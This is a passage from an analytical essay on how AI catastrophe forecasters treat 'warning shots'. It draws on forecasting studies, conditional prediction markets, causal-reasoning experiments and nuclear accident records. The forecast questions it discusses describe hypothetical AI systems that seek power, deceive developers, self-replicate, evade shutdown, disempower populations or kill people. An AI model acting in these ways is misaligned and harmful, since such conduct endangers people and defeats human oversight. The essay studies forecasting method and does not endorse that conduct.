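### Ten minutes and one hour

Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 crux questions and about an hour on each of four. One question was labeled "Warning shot". Another, "Escalating warning shots", asked about two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people, and participants forecast it twice, first quickly and then at length. The table gives each group's medians for these questions and for three others about events that fit our definition of a warning shot.

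| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: catastrophe if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (ten minutes) | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
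| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software better than itself at writing AI (ten minutes) | 10% | 30% | 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| A developer disables an expensive AI that has sought power (ten minutes) | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one hour) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

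In most rows, both groups think catastrophe is more likely if the event happens, as we would expect if the evidential effect outweighs the causal one. But the concerned group reversed itself on escalating warning shots. After ten minutes' thought, the median member would have raised their estimate to 37% if such shots occurred. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the 23.4% for worlds without them. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this change as a reason to doubt that such forecasts are robust.

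The reversal has several possible explanations, and it isn't clear from the study which are correct. The evidential effect may come to mind sooner. People can see immediately that AI is dangerous if it has killed many people, but they need longer to work out what governments would do about it. Perhaps the ten-minute answers are therefore mostly evidential, and the longer ones are closer to the sum of the two effects. Participants with an hour to think might also have drifted towards asking what the killings would cause.

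Another possibility is that the participants' beliefs changed between the two forecasts. Politicians were starting to pay attention to AI risk during those weeks, and some of the concerned group were becoming more hopeful as a result. In late May, they might have expected a stronger response to a disaster than they had in April.

The reversal could also be partly noise. The concerned group's answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%, and the median of eleven answers is the sixth-highest, so two or three people changing their minds could move it a long way. The medians also don't describe any one person's beliefs. An overall estimate has to lie between the two conditional ones, so a forecaster whose overall estimate was 25% couldn't hold both of the concerned group's figures in the one-hour row, 17% and 23.4%.

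More thinking time can't be the whole explanation, because the skeptics' estimates moved the other way. The median given escalating warning shots rose from 0.32% after ten minutes to 1.3% after an hour, thirteen times their usual figure. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that skeptics tended to believe that AI was unlikely to do substantial harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of harm. Escalating warning shots would suggest they were wrong about both.

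The word "escalating" matters because if one AI system kills many people and a later one kills more, whatever people did after the first disaster evidently didn't prevent the second. The event is therefore evidence about the response as well as about alignment, and a skeptic who was counting on a good response would have two reasons to raise her estimate. The concerned participants already expected AI to be dangerous, so they had less to learn from the killings. Their position resembles Anders's in the opening example, and the skeptics' position resembles Ruth's.

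The software question produced much more agreement. All but one participant thought it would be a bad sign if an AI, without being asked, wrote and deployed software better than itself at writing AI. The other said it would make no difference. This may be because the event would alarm people who follow AI closely but kill nobody, so governments might not do very much in response. In that case the causal effect would be small and would do little to offset the bad news.

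### Two explanations for one pair of numbers

Even if the hour-long medians, 17% and 23.4%, were one person's considered beliefs, they would be compatible with quite different views about warning shots.

Suppose, as in the worked example, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if alignment is hard and 4% if it is easy. One forecaster might think that nobody would respond to a warning shot, but also that the most dangerous AI systems wouldn't reveal that they were dangerous, so a visible disaster would be mildly reassuring. If she puts the chance that alignment is hard at 54% without a warning shot and 36% with one, her estimates of catastrophe are 23.4% and 17%. The causal effect is zero, so the whole difference of −6.4 points is evidential.

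Another forecaster also thinks there is a 54% chance that alignment is hard without a warning shot, but he believes a warning shot would triple the odds, raising the chance to 78%. If nobody responded more strongly than they would have otherwise, the risk would then be 32%. He estimates 17%, so he must expect the response to cut the risk by 47%. His evidential effect is +8.6 points and his causal effect is −15 points, which also add up to −6.4.

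These two people would give the survey identical answers, but they disagree about what matters most to someone deciding whether to publicise an incident. The woman thinks publicity would achieve nothing, and the man thinks it could almost halve the risk. Asking more people like them the same question would not help us learn which of them is right.

The opposite signs also matter for choosing crux questions. Rosenberg and colleagues score each question by its value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. They express the score as a percentage of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For the median concerned participant, the "Warning shot" question scored 0.41%, and the hour-long question about escalating warning shots scored 0.22%.

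These scores are low partly because participants thought the events were unlikely. The evidential and causal effects may also have partly cancelled each other out, as in the earlier example where a warning shot looked useless as a crux question.

One question without that problem asked whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own catastrophe estimates. It scored 2.43% for the concerned group, the highest of any question due to resolve by 2030. The group's median estimate of catastrophe was 6% if this happened and 32.4% if it didn't.

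Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated the three researchers' change of mind as a sign that something else had happened by 2030, such as new evidence that would also convince the participants. The researchers becoming less worried would not itself make the world five times safer, so this is probably the closest the study comes to a purely evidential effect.

### What participants wrote about dangerous capabilities

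The best record of participants' reasons concerns the last row of the table. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (now METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced models could devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

Riley thought that the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that very capable AI was closer. "I don't know how it all washes out," Riley added. Riley's estimates of 35% with the finding and 23.9% without it, given earlier, combine the two effects. They suggest that the second outweighed the first, but they don't show how large either was, and Riley may not have known.

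Another concerned participant, Xander, started from a baseline of 35% and added ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. This reason is evidential, but Xander took the finding as evidence about the speed of AI progress rather than about alignment difficulty. Faster progress could make both warning shots and catastrophe more likely, so speed is also a confounder, which the simple model leaves out.

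Zoe, also in the concerned group, would have been slightly less worried. She reasoned that it would be encouraging if evaluators were good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030. Wesley agreed that the finding would be good news overall, and said that catastrophe seemed less likely "in worlds where this happens", which describes observational conditioning almost exactly. Neither argument depends on the finding itself improving anything.

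Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the reasons some concerned participants gave for lowering their estimates. The finding might trigger a policy response, and it would suggest that evaluations were working. It might also mean that AI systems with these abilities were aligned, since evaluators had detected them. If humanity survived the demonstration, that would suggest people could contain dangerous systems during testing.

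Of these reasons, only the policy response is a causal effect. The others are good news that the finding would reveal, and they would hold even if governments ignored it. The evidential effect of a warning shot can therefore lower the estimate even without a policy response. A forecaster who says that a warning shot would lower her estimate might expect a strong response, or might find the event reassuring.

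James, a skeptic, expected people to put more effort into alignment and safeguards if the answer was yes. This was one reason he thought the capabilities weren't very likely to be dangerous, a view no other skeptic held. His other reasons included that models might only barely have the abilities or might never use them in the real world. He therefore doubted that the finding would be strong evidence and also expected it to do some good.

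The median concerned participant gave 25% if evaluators reported these capabilities and 22.8% if they didn't. Although these medians are close, the written reasons show that many concerned participants thought the answer mattered a good deal, some because a report would raise their estimates and others because it would lower them. When the researchers compared each skeptic with each concerned participant, they found that the answer would have brought many pairs closer together and moved a few further apart.

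Participants were similarly divided over the effect of the world economy growing by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought that this would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no net effect. Growth that fast isn't a warning shot, but Xander's reasoning about it also applies to warning shots. He assumed that such growth would require AI beyond human ability, so if humanity had survived a year of it, the AI hadn't killed everyone within that year. He would then have lowered his estimate to perhaps 25%. Surviving an event is evidence that people can survive events of that kind, and this evidence can also lower a conditional estimate.

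### When the response came first

The participants also changed their overall estimates during the project in reaction to real events. GPT-4 had just become available, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. The group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

Three of the six gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public opinion made coordination and a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and wrote, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species went extinct after humans arose, another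 had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and the last gave no reason.

These changes come closer to isolating the role of the response than any of the conditional forecasts do, although GPT-4's release wasn't an incident. Participants already knew about GPT-4 when they gave their first estimates in April, so those estimates should have included whatever they had learned about AI from it. Over the next few weeks, the evidence about AI stayed roughly the same, and participants learned mostly about how people were reacting.

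The drops in these three people's estimates show how much a better response mattered to them, not how much of that response GPT-4 caused. The evidence is also only three people's accounts of why they changed their minds, and the person who went from 60% to 30% said the response was only part of the explanation.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants often hadn't expected to change their estimates much if particular policies came into force, yet a few of them changed their estimates substantially when policymakers merely began to pay attention. The researchers take this as a sign that people may not update as they predict.

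The third participant's remark suggests a more specific explanation, which is that a forecaster who hasn't thought about regulation will give a P(C|W) that leaves out most of the causal effect. She would be right to lower her estimate when she remembered regulation, but a forecaster who had already included it would be double counting if she did the same. An analyst who has only their answers can't tell which of them should make the adjustment.

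### Conditional trees and the case of administrative disempowerment

The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a method for finding better crux questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000, a narrower outcome than the one in the adversarial collaboration. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions and asked two small panels for detailed forecasts on some of them.

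A conditional tree starts with an overall estimate and branches according to whether some event happens. Each branch ends in a revised estimate, and further events can be added in between. It looks like the causal diagram in the previous section, but its links don't have to be causal. McCaslin and colleagues state that they didn't limit the trees to causal relationships or ask about causes in the interviews. The trees therefore give P(C|W), but don't show how much of it the warning shot would cause.

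Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, both panels gave the highest value of information to one called "Administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves yes if AI systems do any of several things to a country's population, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of people for more than a year, keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of people for at least three months.

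The experts' average estimate of extinction was 17% before they considered any such event. Five of them answered the question about administrative disempowerment. On average, they gave it a 37% chance and thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if it happened. Because the experts had answered different sets of questions, McCaslin and colleagues applied that multiplier to the whole group's 17%, which gives an estimate of about 32% after the warning shot. One of the five, who gave the event only a 5% chance, accounted for a good part of the increase with a multiplier of 3. The other four multipliers average about 1.6.

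The superforecasters' average depended far more on one person. They started at 0.25% and thought, on average, that the warning shot would make extinction thirteen times as likely. One of the eight gave the warning shot a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The multipliers of the other seven average one. Three of them wouldn't have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs.

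The outlier's answers are coherent but have an odd implication. A 0.5% chance of the event multiplied by a 10% chance of extinction given the event is 0.05%, so half of this forecaster's total estimate came from worlds in which AI disempowers people in this way by 2030. If 2030 passed without the event, the estimate should halve. McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the extreme answer was a typing error and decided it was probably genuine.

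The experts also rated two other questions that the researchers called warning shots, and neither event would change their estimates as much. They gave a 66% chance that, by 2030, an AI system from a leading laboratory would cause a costly incident that developers or experts attributed to deception. If it happened, they would multiply their estimates by only 1.1. An event that a forecaster already expects can't raise her estimate very far. At 66%, she could coherently multiply it by at most about 1.5, even if she thought extinction was impossible without the event.

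The experts gave a 54% chance that developers would shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, and they would multiply their catastrophe estimates by 1.4 if that happened. If it does not happen by then, they would multiply their estimates by about 0.6, reducing the average from 17% to about 10%. Forecasters who would raise their estimates after a warning shot should also lower them when a period passes without one.

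The superforecasters, but not the experts, also rated a question about an event that includes a failed response. That question belongs with the discussion of better question designs.

### Will Aldred's question

The Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader, Will Aldred, objected to the diagram of the experts' answers. He read it as showing that the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with an administrative warning shot as without one. He accepted that a warning shot probably means we live in a world where AI is more dangerous, but said it could also make AI leaders, policymakers and the public take the risk much more seriously, which might reduce the risk overall.

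Aldred thought it far from obvious which of these would be larger, so he wondered why the experts were so confident. Perhaps they expected the warning to spur few people to act, or hadn't considered that it might prompt any action. He also noted that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding warning shots.

These are the evidential and causal effects, and Aldred noticed that the diagram gave only their sum. His guess that the experts had overlooked the response is plausible, since one participant in the adversarial collaboration reported doing much the same with regulation. However, the worked example showed that experts could give a higher estimate after a warning shot without thinking that it would increase the risk, which is a problem for one of his assumptions.

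The Forecasting Research Institute replied with three considerations. The first was that only four to six experts had answered each question, so readers should not put too much weight on any particular number. That is fair, especially since one of the five experts on this question had tripled their estimate.

The reply also suggested that experts might expect this kind of warning shot to produce a weak reaction, or to be especially hard to recover from. These are separate explanations in the causal model. A weak reaction would make the causal effect small, so the evidence would raise the estimate. Difficulty recovering would add to the danger directly, through the arrow from W to C that the simple model leaves out. Administrative disempowerment could plausibly both weaken the reaction and make recovery harder, because people who can't vote, move freely or use the internet are less able to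 organise a response.

Experts might also learn less about alignment from this event than its name suggests. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary of the question, AI systems have to do the restricting, but they need not act against the wishes of the people who run them. A government that used AI to freeze its opponents' bank accounts might meet that condition. An expert could then raise her estimate because she had learned that governments were willing to give AI such powers. She might also expect little help from a government that had caused the problem on purpose.

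Third, the institute considered the earlier result on escalating warning shots. Many of the experts had also belonged to the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, and that group would have lowered its estimates if AI had killed large numbers of people. The institute attributed this mostly to the reasons Aldred had given. It suggested that the studies' results might differ because the questions were worded differently, or because the few experts who happened to receive the administrative question were pessimistic about how society would respond.

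That comparison is accurate for the hour-long forecasts, in which the concerned group's median fell to 17%. In the ten-minute forecasts it rose to 37%. If we compare the administrative question with the ten-minute forecasts, the two studies agree that a warning shot raises the estimate. Experts on the conditional-trees panel answered three to six questions each, and the researchers advised spending about twenty minutes on each question, so it isn't clear which of the earlier results is the better comparison.

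The institute had also posted its question on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and expected to learn more from the answers. A larger sample would show whether 1.9 is a typical multiplier or reflects five unusual people. It still wouldn't answer Aldred, because a panel that expected nobody to react to the warning shot and a panel that found it much more alarming but expected a strong reaction could both report that extinction would be 1.9 times as likely.

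## Betting markets and laboratory experiments on observing versus intervening

Manifold, one of the sites where the Forecasting Research Institute posted its questions, is a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Traders lose by answering a different question from the one the contract asks, so a market favours one of the two readings that the surveys leave open. However, it favours the observational reading, which doesn't help somebody deciding whether to bring about a warning shot.

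### How a refund sets the price

In a conditional market, traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if a warning shot happens by 2030 and AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. If no warning shot happens by 2030, the seller refunds the buyer's money.

Suppose a trader accepts all nine numbers in the worked example, so she knows that causing a warning shot would put the risk of catastrophe at 16.5%. Somebody offers her the contract for 16.5 cents. To see whether that price is fair, imagine she buys one contract in each of the 10,000 possible worlds. In the 6,000 worlds without a warning shot, she gets her money back. In the other 4,000, she spends $660 and 930 contracts pay her a dollar each, so she makes $270.

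She should therefore keep buying, and so should everyone who shares her beliefs, until the price reaches 23.25 cents. At that price the 4,000 contracts cost $930, which is exactly what they pay. In general, her expected profit on a contract is

P(W) × [P(C|W) − price]

which is zero only when the price equals P(C|W). She isn't confused about cause and effect. But the refund removes the worlds without a warning shot from her accounts, and two thirds of those are easy worlds. A trader who insisted on the causal figure would lose money to one who didn't.

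Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described another way to build the same bet in his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*. In his example, one contract pays if the United States moves troops, and another pays if it moves troops and there is a war. Dividing the second price by the first gives the chance of war if the troops move. In the warning-shot example, the two prices would be 40 cents and 9.3 cents, which again gives 23.25%.

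In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) discusses a real play-money market on nuclear war. It put the chance of somebody launching a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the implied chance without one was 5.4%. Dynomight thinks the gap is probably explained by the clashes a no-fly zone would have caused between NATO and Russian aircraft. But the same prices would also make sense if a no-fly zone had no effect on the risk and was only evidence that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

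Putting the condition well before the outcome, as the contract above does with 2030 and 2100, rules out reverse causation, since a catastrophe in 2080 can't cause an incident in 2029. It doesn't remove confounding by alignment difficulty, which comes before both.

### The dispute over decision markets

Hanson wants organisations to use conditional prices to make decisions. He calls the idea decision markets, or "futarchy" when a government uses it. In *My Best Idea* (2026) he dates the idea to April 1996 and says organisations have begun to try it only in the last few years.

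Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that futarchy can't work as it stands, because decisions should be based on P(A|do(B)), while market prices estimate P(A|B). Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, as an example with two coins shows. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that the result is heads. Each coin has a market, and the organizer will flip the coin whose contract closes at the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

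Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point, but a trader should pay more for coin B because other people may find out before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the bet will stand and she will win. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market with a rule that he would reveal which kind coin B was a day before the close. Traders pushed coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the site.

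Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but he argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that they do so only when the decision draws on information that the prices lack. He thinks serious distortions are rare. To prevent them, he suggests letting the decision-makers trade, so that the price reflects what they know, and measuring prices just before a clearly announced decision. In a later reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that both of Dynomight's coin markets (the second reveals the coin on an unpredictable day) give badly biased prices. He blames the order of events and advises against letting traders set a price before new information comes out and somebody then decides.

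Dynomight and Hanson are closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. In the comments under the 2025 essay, Dynomight asked Hanson whether he was claiming that prices converge to P(A|do(B)). Hanson answered that they converge to whichever conditional estimate is most profitable, and that decisions should use that estimate. For the purposes of his argument, he took no position on which estimate that was. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, so long as people treat their prices as sceptically as they would an observational study.

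*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can create a confounder even if the market fully controls the decision. Suppose a government lets a market decide whether to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that people approve such wasteful projects only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts on national welfare that are conditional on approval. The market then approves the bull, although everyone knows that it is a waste of money. This requires traders to share a belief that may have no good basis, and the essay concedes that its real-world evidence is circumstantial. It cites an internal market at Ford in which employees bet on whether customers would like proposed car features, if Ford tested them. Unpopular features traded too high, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only features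 with some merit.

Hanson's remedies are of little help in forecasting a warning shot, whichever side is right about futarchy. They all concern managing a decision, and nobody decides that a warning shot will happen. Whether one happens depends partly on how hard alignment is, and there is no insider who knows this and could be invited to trade.

His diagnosis does apply here. If traders already knew that alignment was hard, the prices in the worked example would be 30 cents with a warning shot and 38 cents without one, and the difference would be the causal effect in hard worlds. The distortion comes entirely from what traders don't know and would learn from the warning shot. The essay on the bronze bull makes the same point about markets generally, that the bias is worst when individual traders have poor information, which is also when people most want to rely on a market. This applies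 to alignment difficulty, since hardly anyone would claim to have good information about it.

### Rolling a die for the condition

Both sides accept that randomising the condition would remove the bias. In Dynomight's 2022 version, the decision-maker announces that she will roll a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everybody gets a refund and she decides however she likes, including by following the market prices. On a 20, the bets stand and she decides by flipping a coin.

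Traders then care only about worlds in which a coin made the choice. If somebody could randomize warning shots this way, the coin would be as likely to come up heads in a hard world as in an easy one. The contracts would settle at 16.5 cents with a warning shot and 20.9 cents without, and the difference of −4.4 points would be the causal effect.

The refunds on the other 19 numbers are essential. If a coin decided whether a warning shot happened 5% of the time, but all bets stood even when the coin wasn't used, the price given a warning shot in the worked example would fall only from 23.25 cents to about 22.8. Nearly all the warning shots would still have arisen in the ordinary way.

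The refunds also discourage trading. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests randomising only 0.1% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence of.) A trader won't spend an hour on a bet that is called off 999 times in 1,000, so the post proposes making the subsidies a thousand times larger and taking them back whenever the bets are called off. Commenters doubted that anyone would tie up so much money. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that refunds make manipulation cheap. A contractor bidding for government work could push up the price of its own bid and would almost always get its money back. If bets stand 1% of the time and officials usually follow the prices, the contractor could risk about 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit.

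The die-roll scheme can't be used for a real warning shot. One commenter on the EDT post points out that it covers only actions by people who agree to take part. He would like to know his chances if Apple sued him, for example, but he can't commit Apple to a die roll. An AI incident is a harder case still, because no company or person chooses it. To make one happen on a roll of 20, someone would have to let a dangerous system loose on purpose, and that would be a different event. An agent that steals its access keys because somebody told it to or removed its safeguards shows much less about how well its training worked.

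Secrecy would also be a problem, because traders have to know about the die or they will go on betting as before. But if they know, so does everyone else, and a public that suspects an incident was arranged may not respond to it.

A staged demonstration comes closer because its audience knows it is staged anyway. A laboratory could prepare one, announce that a die and a coin would determine whether it went ahead, and let people bet on what would follow. The prices would estimate the demonstration's effect. With the 20% chance of a strong response assumed earlier for a staged event, the price would be 19.8 cents if the demonstration went ahead and 20.9 cents if it didn't. The market would have to be accurate to within a cent on an outcome in 2100 to be useful.

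### What Manifold's traders paid

The market on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions is much less accurate than that. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders bet on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, given each of several possible earlier events. In May 2026 it showed these prices.

| Condition | Extinction-level outcome if it happens | If it doesn't |
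|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050, and the response is insufficient | 66% | 4% |
| Somebody shuts down an AI system for power-seeking by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

All the gaps are in the same direction as in the experts' answers in *Conditional Trees*, but wider. The experts' estimate of extinction given administrative disempowerment was 1.9 times their overall estimate. On Manifold, extinction is more than four times as likely with it as without it. But apparently only two people had traded, and 230 units of mana, the site's play money, had changed hands. Manifold offers newcomers 1,000 mana to start trading, so one new user could have outspent everybody so far.

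The prices also contradict each other. An overall estimate has to lie between the two conditional ones, so the revenue prices imply that the overall risk of extinction is at most 13%, while the power-seeking prices imply that it is at least 13%. Rounding aside, both can hold only if it is certain that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050. In a busy market, somebody would have made a profit by correcting this.

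A separate market, Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, put the probability of the event itself at 34% in December 2025. It apparently had five traders and a volume of 65 mana. One trader complained that the criteria were far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment, which they took to mean something like an AI taking over a national government. The question's description uses as a comparison the nearly 800,000 accounts that British banks froze in 2019 and 2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. A trader who has overly strict fraud-detection software in mind will learn much less about alignment from a "yes" than one who has a coup in mind, and the price doesn't show which interpretation it reflects.

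Real-money betting might not help much with a question like this. No one could collect on a bet that fewer than 5,000 people are left, so buyers can profit only by selling to someone else before then. Even a trader with a sure win would have to wait until 2100 to be paid, by which time a dollar saved at 4% interest would have grown to about $18. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026) reports that prediction markets have grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, but that sport makes up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two big exchanges it discusses. One market on how often Elon Musk would post in a week drew $686,000.

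Manifold's prices are therefore best read as a couple more survey responses. They are probably observational if the traders followed their incentives, but with stakes this small, we can't be sure they did.

### Seeing and doing in the laboratory

If incentives can't be relied on, it matters whether people distinguish observing from intervening on their own. Psychologists have tested this in tasks where the right answers are known.

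In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) ran four experiments in which people learned about a system only by watching it, then answered questions about what would happen if somebody interfered with it. The first experiment concerned substances in animals' blood. Substance P was raised in half the animals. Raised P always raised H and X, and raised X always raised S. H did not affect S, so the two rose together only because P caused both, like the barometer and the storm.

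If an animal is observed to have high H, its P must be high, and therefore so are X and S, so the right answer to "how likely is S to be high?" is 100%. If a vet instead raises H with an injection, the high H gives no information about P, which is still high in half of all animals, so the right answer is 50%. The participants had never seen an injection. Someone who had learned only that H and S occur together would answer 100% both times.

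A second version of the system guarded against people giving a different answer whenever they read about an injection. H raised S through a chain of other substances, so S would be high whether H was high naturally or by injection. Observing and intervening should therefore give different answers only when H is low. If H is naturally low, S is certainly low. If somebody forces H down, P may still be high and raise S by the other route, so the chance that S is high is 50%.

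Waldmann and Hagmayer report that people made different predictions for seeing and doing, and that these predictions were sensitive to which substances caused which and how strong the links were. This held for both probabilistic and perfectly reliable links. They also describe an earlier experiment by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, published the same year, that used only a verbal description. Participants were told that A usually causes B, that B usually causes C, and that both A and C had happened. They then had to imagine that B had not happened. They were more likely to think that A had still happened if somebody had prevented B than if B had merely failed to occur. That is correct, because the absence of B is evidence against A only when nobody interfered.

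So ordinary people can distinguish observing from intervening without any training in causal diagrams. These tasks gave them a good deal of help, though. Participants knew which way the causal arrows ran, and the question specified whether somebody had observed the event or brought it about. In the first experiment, the two right answers were also far apart, at 100% and 50%.

People do much worse when they have to work out the causal structure themselves. *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) found that participants who only watched a simple causal chain treated the possible causes as independent of each other and systematically chose the wrong model. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) compared people who could only observe a chain with people who could intervene in it, across four studies. In the first experiment, the people who could intervene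 chose the right model more often, and the next two experiments ruled out the explanation that they had simply received more information. Waldmann and Hagmayer summarize similar work by other researchers as showing that learners who can intervene do somewhat better but remain far from ideal.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe are in the observers' position, but with less evidence. The observers saw the chain run many times, whereas nobody has seen a single AI catastrophe, with or without a warning shot before it. Experts also disagree about basic causal links, such as whether dangerous systems produce more visible incidents or fewer. A forecaster who has settled on a causal diagram can probably tell observing from intervening within it, given time. There is much less reason to trust that her diagram is right, or that it resembles other forecasters' diagrams.

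The survey prompt's wording is a separate problem. The experiments always specified whether an event was observed or caused by an intervention, but the prompt didn't. If forecasters read it differently, more intelligence or effort wouldn't make their estimates agree.

### A language model asked about a pause

The same thing happens with AI forecasters. The forecasting company FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. Its estimated chance of an AI-caused event doing more than a billion dollars of damage was 62% if US legislation imposed a pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. A pause looks extremely dangerous if the difference is read as causal.

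In its written reasoning, the model gave the legislation a 1.5% chance and argued that a hostile Congress and president would pass it only after a severe shock, which would also explain the damage. It treated the legislation as evidence that a warning shot had happened. FutureSearch thinks this answered the question well but would mislead a policymaker, who would want to know what a pause would do.

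FutureSearch's solution is to change its forecaster's instructions. The new ones tell it to imagine being in the room with a decision-maker who will act soon, to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and to count every consequence of the decision, including how other people react. The company, which sells the product, reports that this works about as well as advice from a great human forecaster. It bases that judgement on reading the forecaster's reasoning, which is not a controlled test of whether the instructions change the answers in the right way, and it did not rerun the pause question with the new wording.

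Even this wording can be misread. FutureSearch tells its forecaster to consider each option "all things considered", meaning that other people's reactions count. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same phrase for forecasts that include what an event would reveal about the world, which FutureSearch wants to exclude. Someone who had taken part in the adversarial collaboration could follow FutureSearch's instruction as written and give the observational number.

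FutureSearch says its method needs one specific decider, who supplies the context, is deciding soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. A staged demonstration could meet all four conditions, since a laboratory knows what it plans to show and can't unpublish it. A real incident has no decider, so it doesn't meet the first condition. The forecaster has to imagine one, and the size of the causal effect will depend on whether she imagines someone staging an incident, leaking one, or failing to prevent it.

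## Nuclear accidents and near misses: what they revealed and what they changed

Unlike AI catastrophes, nuclear reactor accidents have a historical record against which forecasts can be tested. Before the best-known accidents, engineers had estimated how often reactors would fail, and regulators kept records on the same reactors for decades afterwards. We can therefore ask how far an accident should have moved the estimates and whether it made reactors safer.

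### What Three Mile Island revealed

In March 1979, part of the core melted in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident cost billions of dollars, and it is still the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

A government study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, had estimated how often this should happen. It traced the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could damage a core and added up their probabilities. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, give its estimate as one case of core damage in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

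They also explain a simple way to update such an estimate. We treat it as if it were a record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, then add what has happened since:

new estimate = (a + new accidents) / (b + new reactor-years)

A larger *b* means more confidence in the earlier estimate, so each accident moves it less.

Suppose, as a round number, that American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. If we treat the WASH-1400 estimate as a record of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, adding the operating record gives 2 in 20,500, or about one in 10,000, which doubles the estimate. If we start from the upper bound, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque round to one in 3,500, the new estimate is one in 2,000. The operating record alone would give one in 500, forty times the WASH-1400 estimate.

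The assumed 500 reactor-years hardly affects the first of these results, since 1,000 would give one in 10,500. The result depends mainly on how much we trusted the engineers, and we can update that trust as Ruth updated her belief about alignment difficulty. Suppose a forecaster in 1978 gave a 90% chance that the study was right and a 10% chance that the true rate was ten times higher. The chance of exactly one accident in 500 reactor-years is 2.4% if the study was right and 19.5% if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of eight. After the accident, she should put the chance that the study was wrong at 47%. Her overall estimate of the accident rate rises from about one in 10,500 reactor-years to one in 3,800.

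All these calculations assume that reactors, operators and rules stay as they were in March 1979. They therefore give the evidential effect alone.

Even here, people could disagree about which accidents to count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use a list of partial core melts that includes five between 1959 and 1969. These involved experimental, sodium-cooled and gas-cooled designs, among others, and none was in a pressurised-water reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. A forecaster who thought those accidents were relevant would already have doubted the official estimate, and would have learned less from the 1979 accident.

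### What Three Mile Island changed

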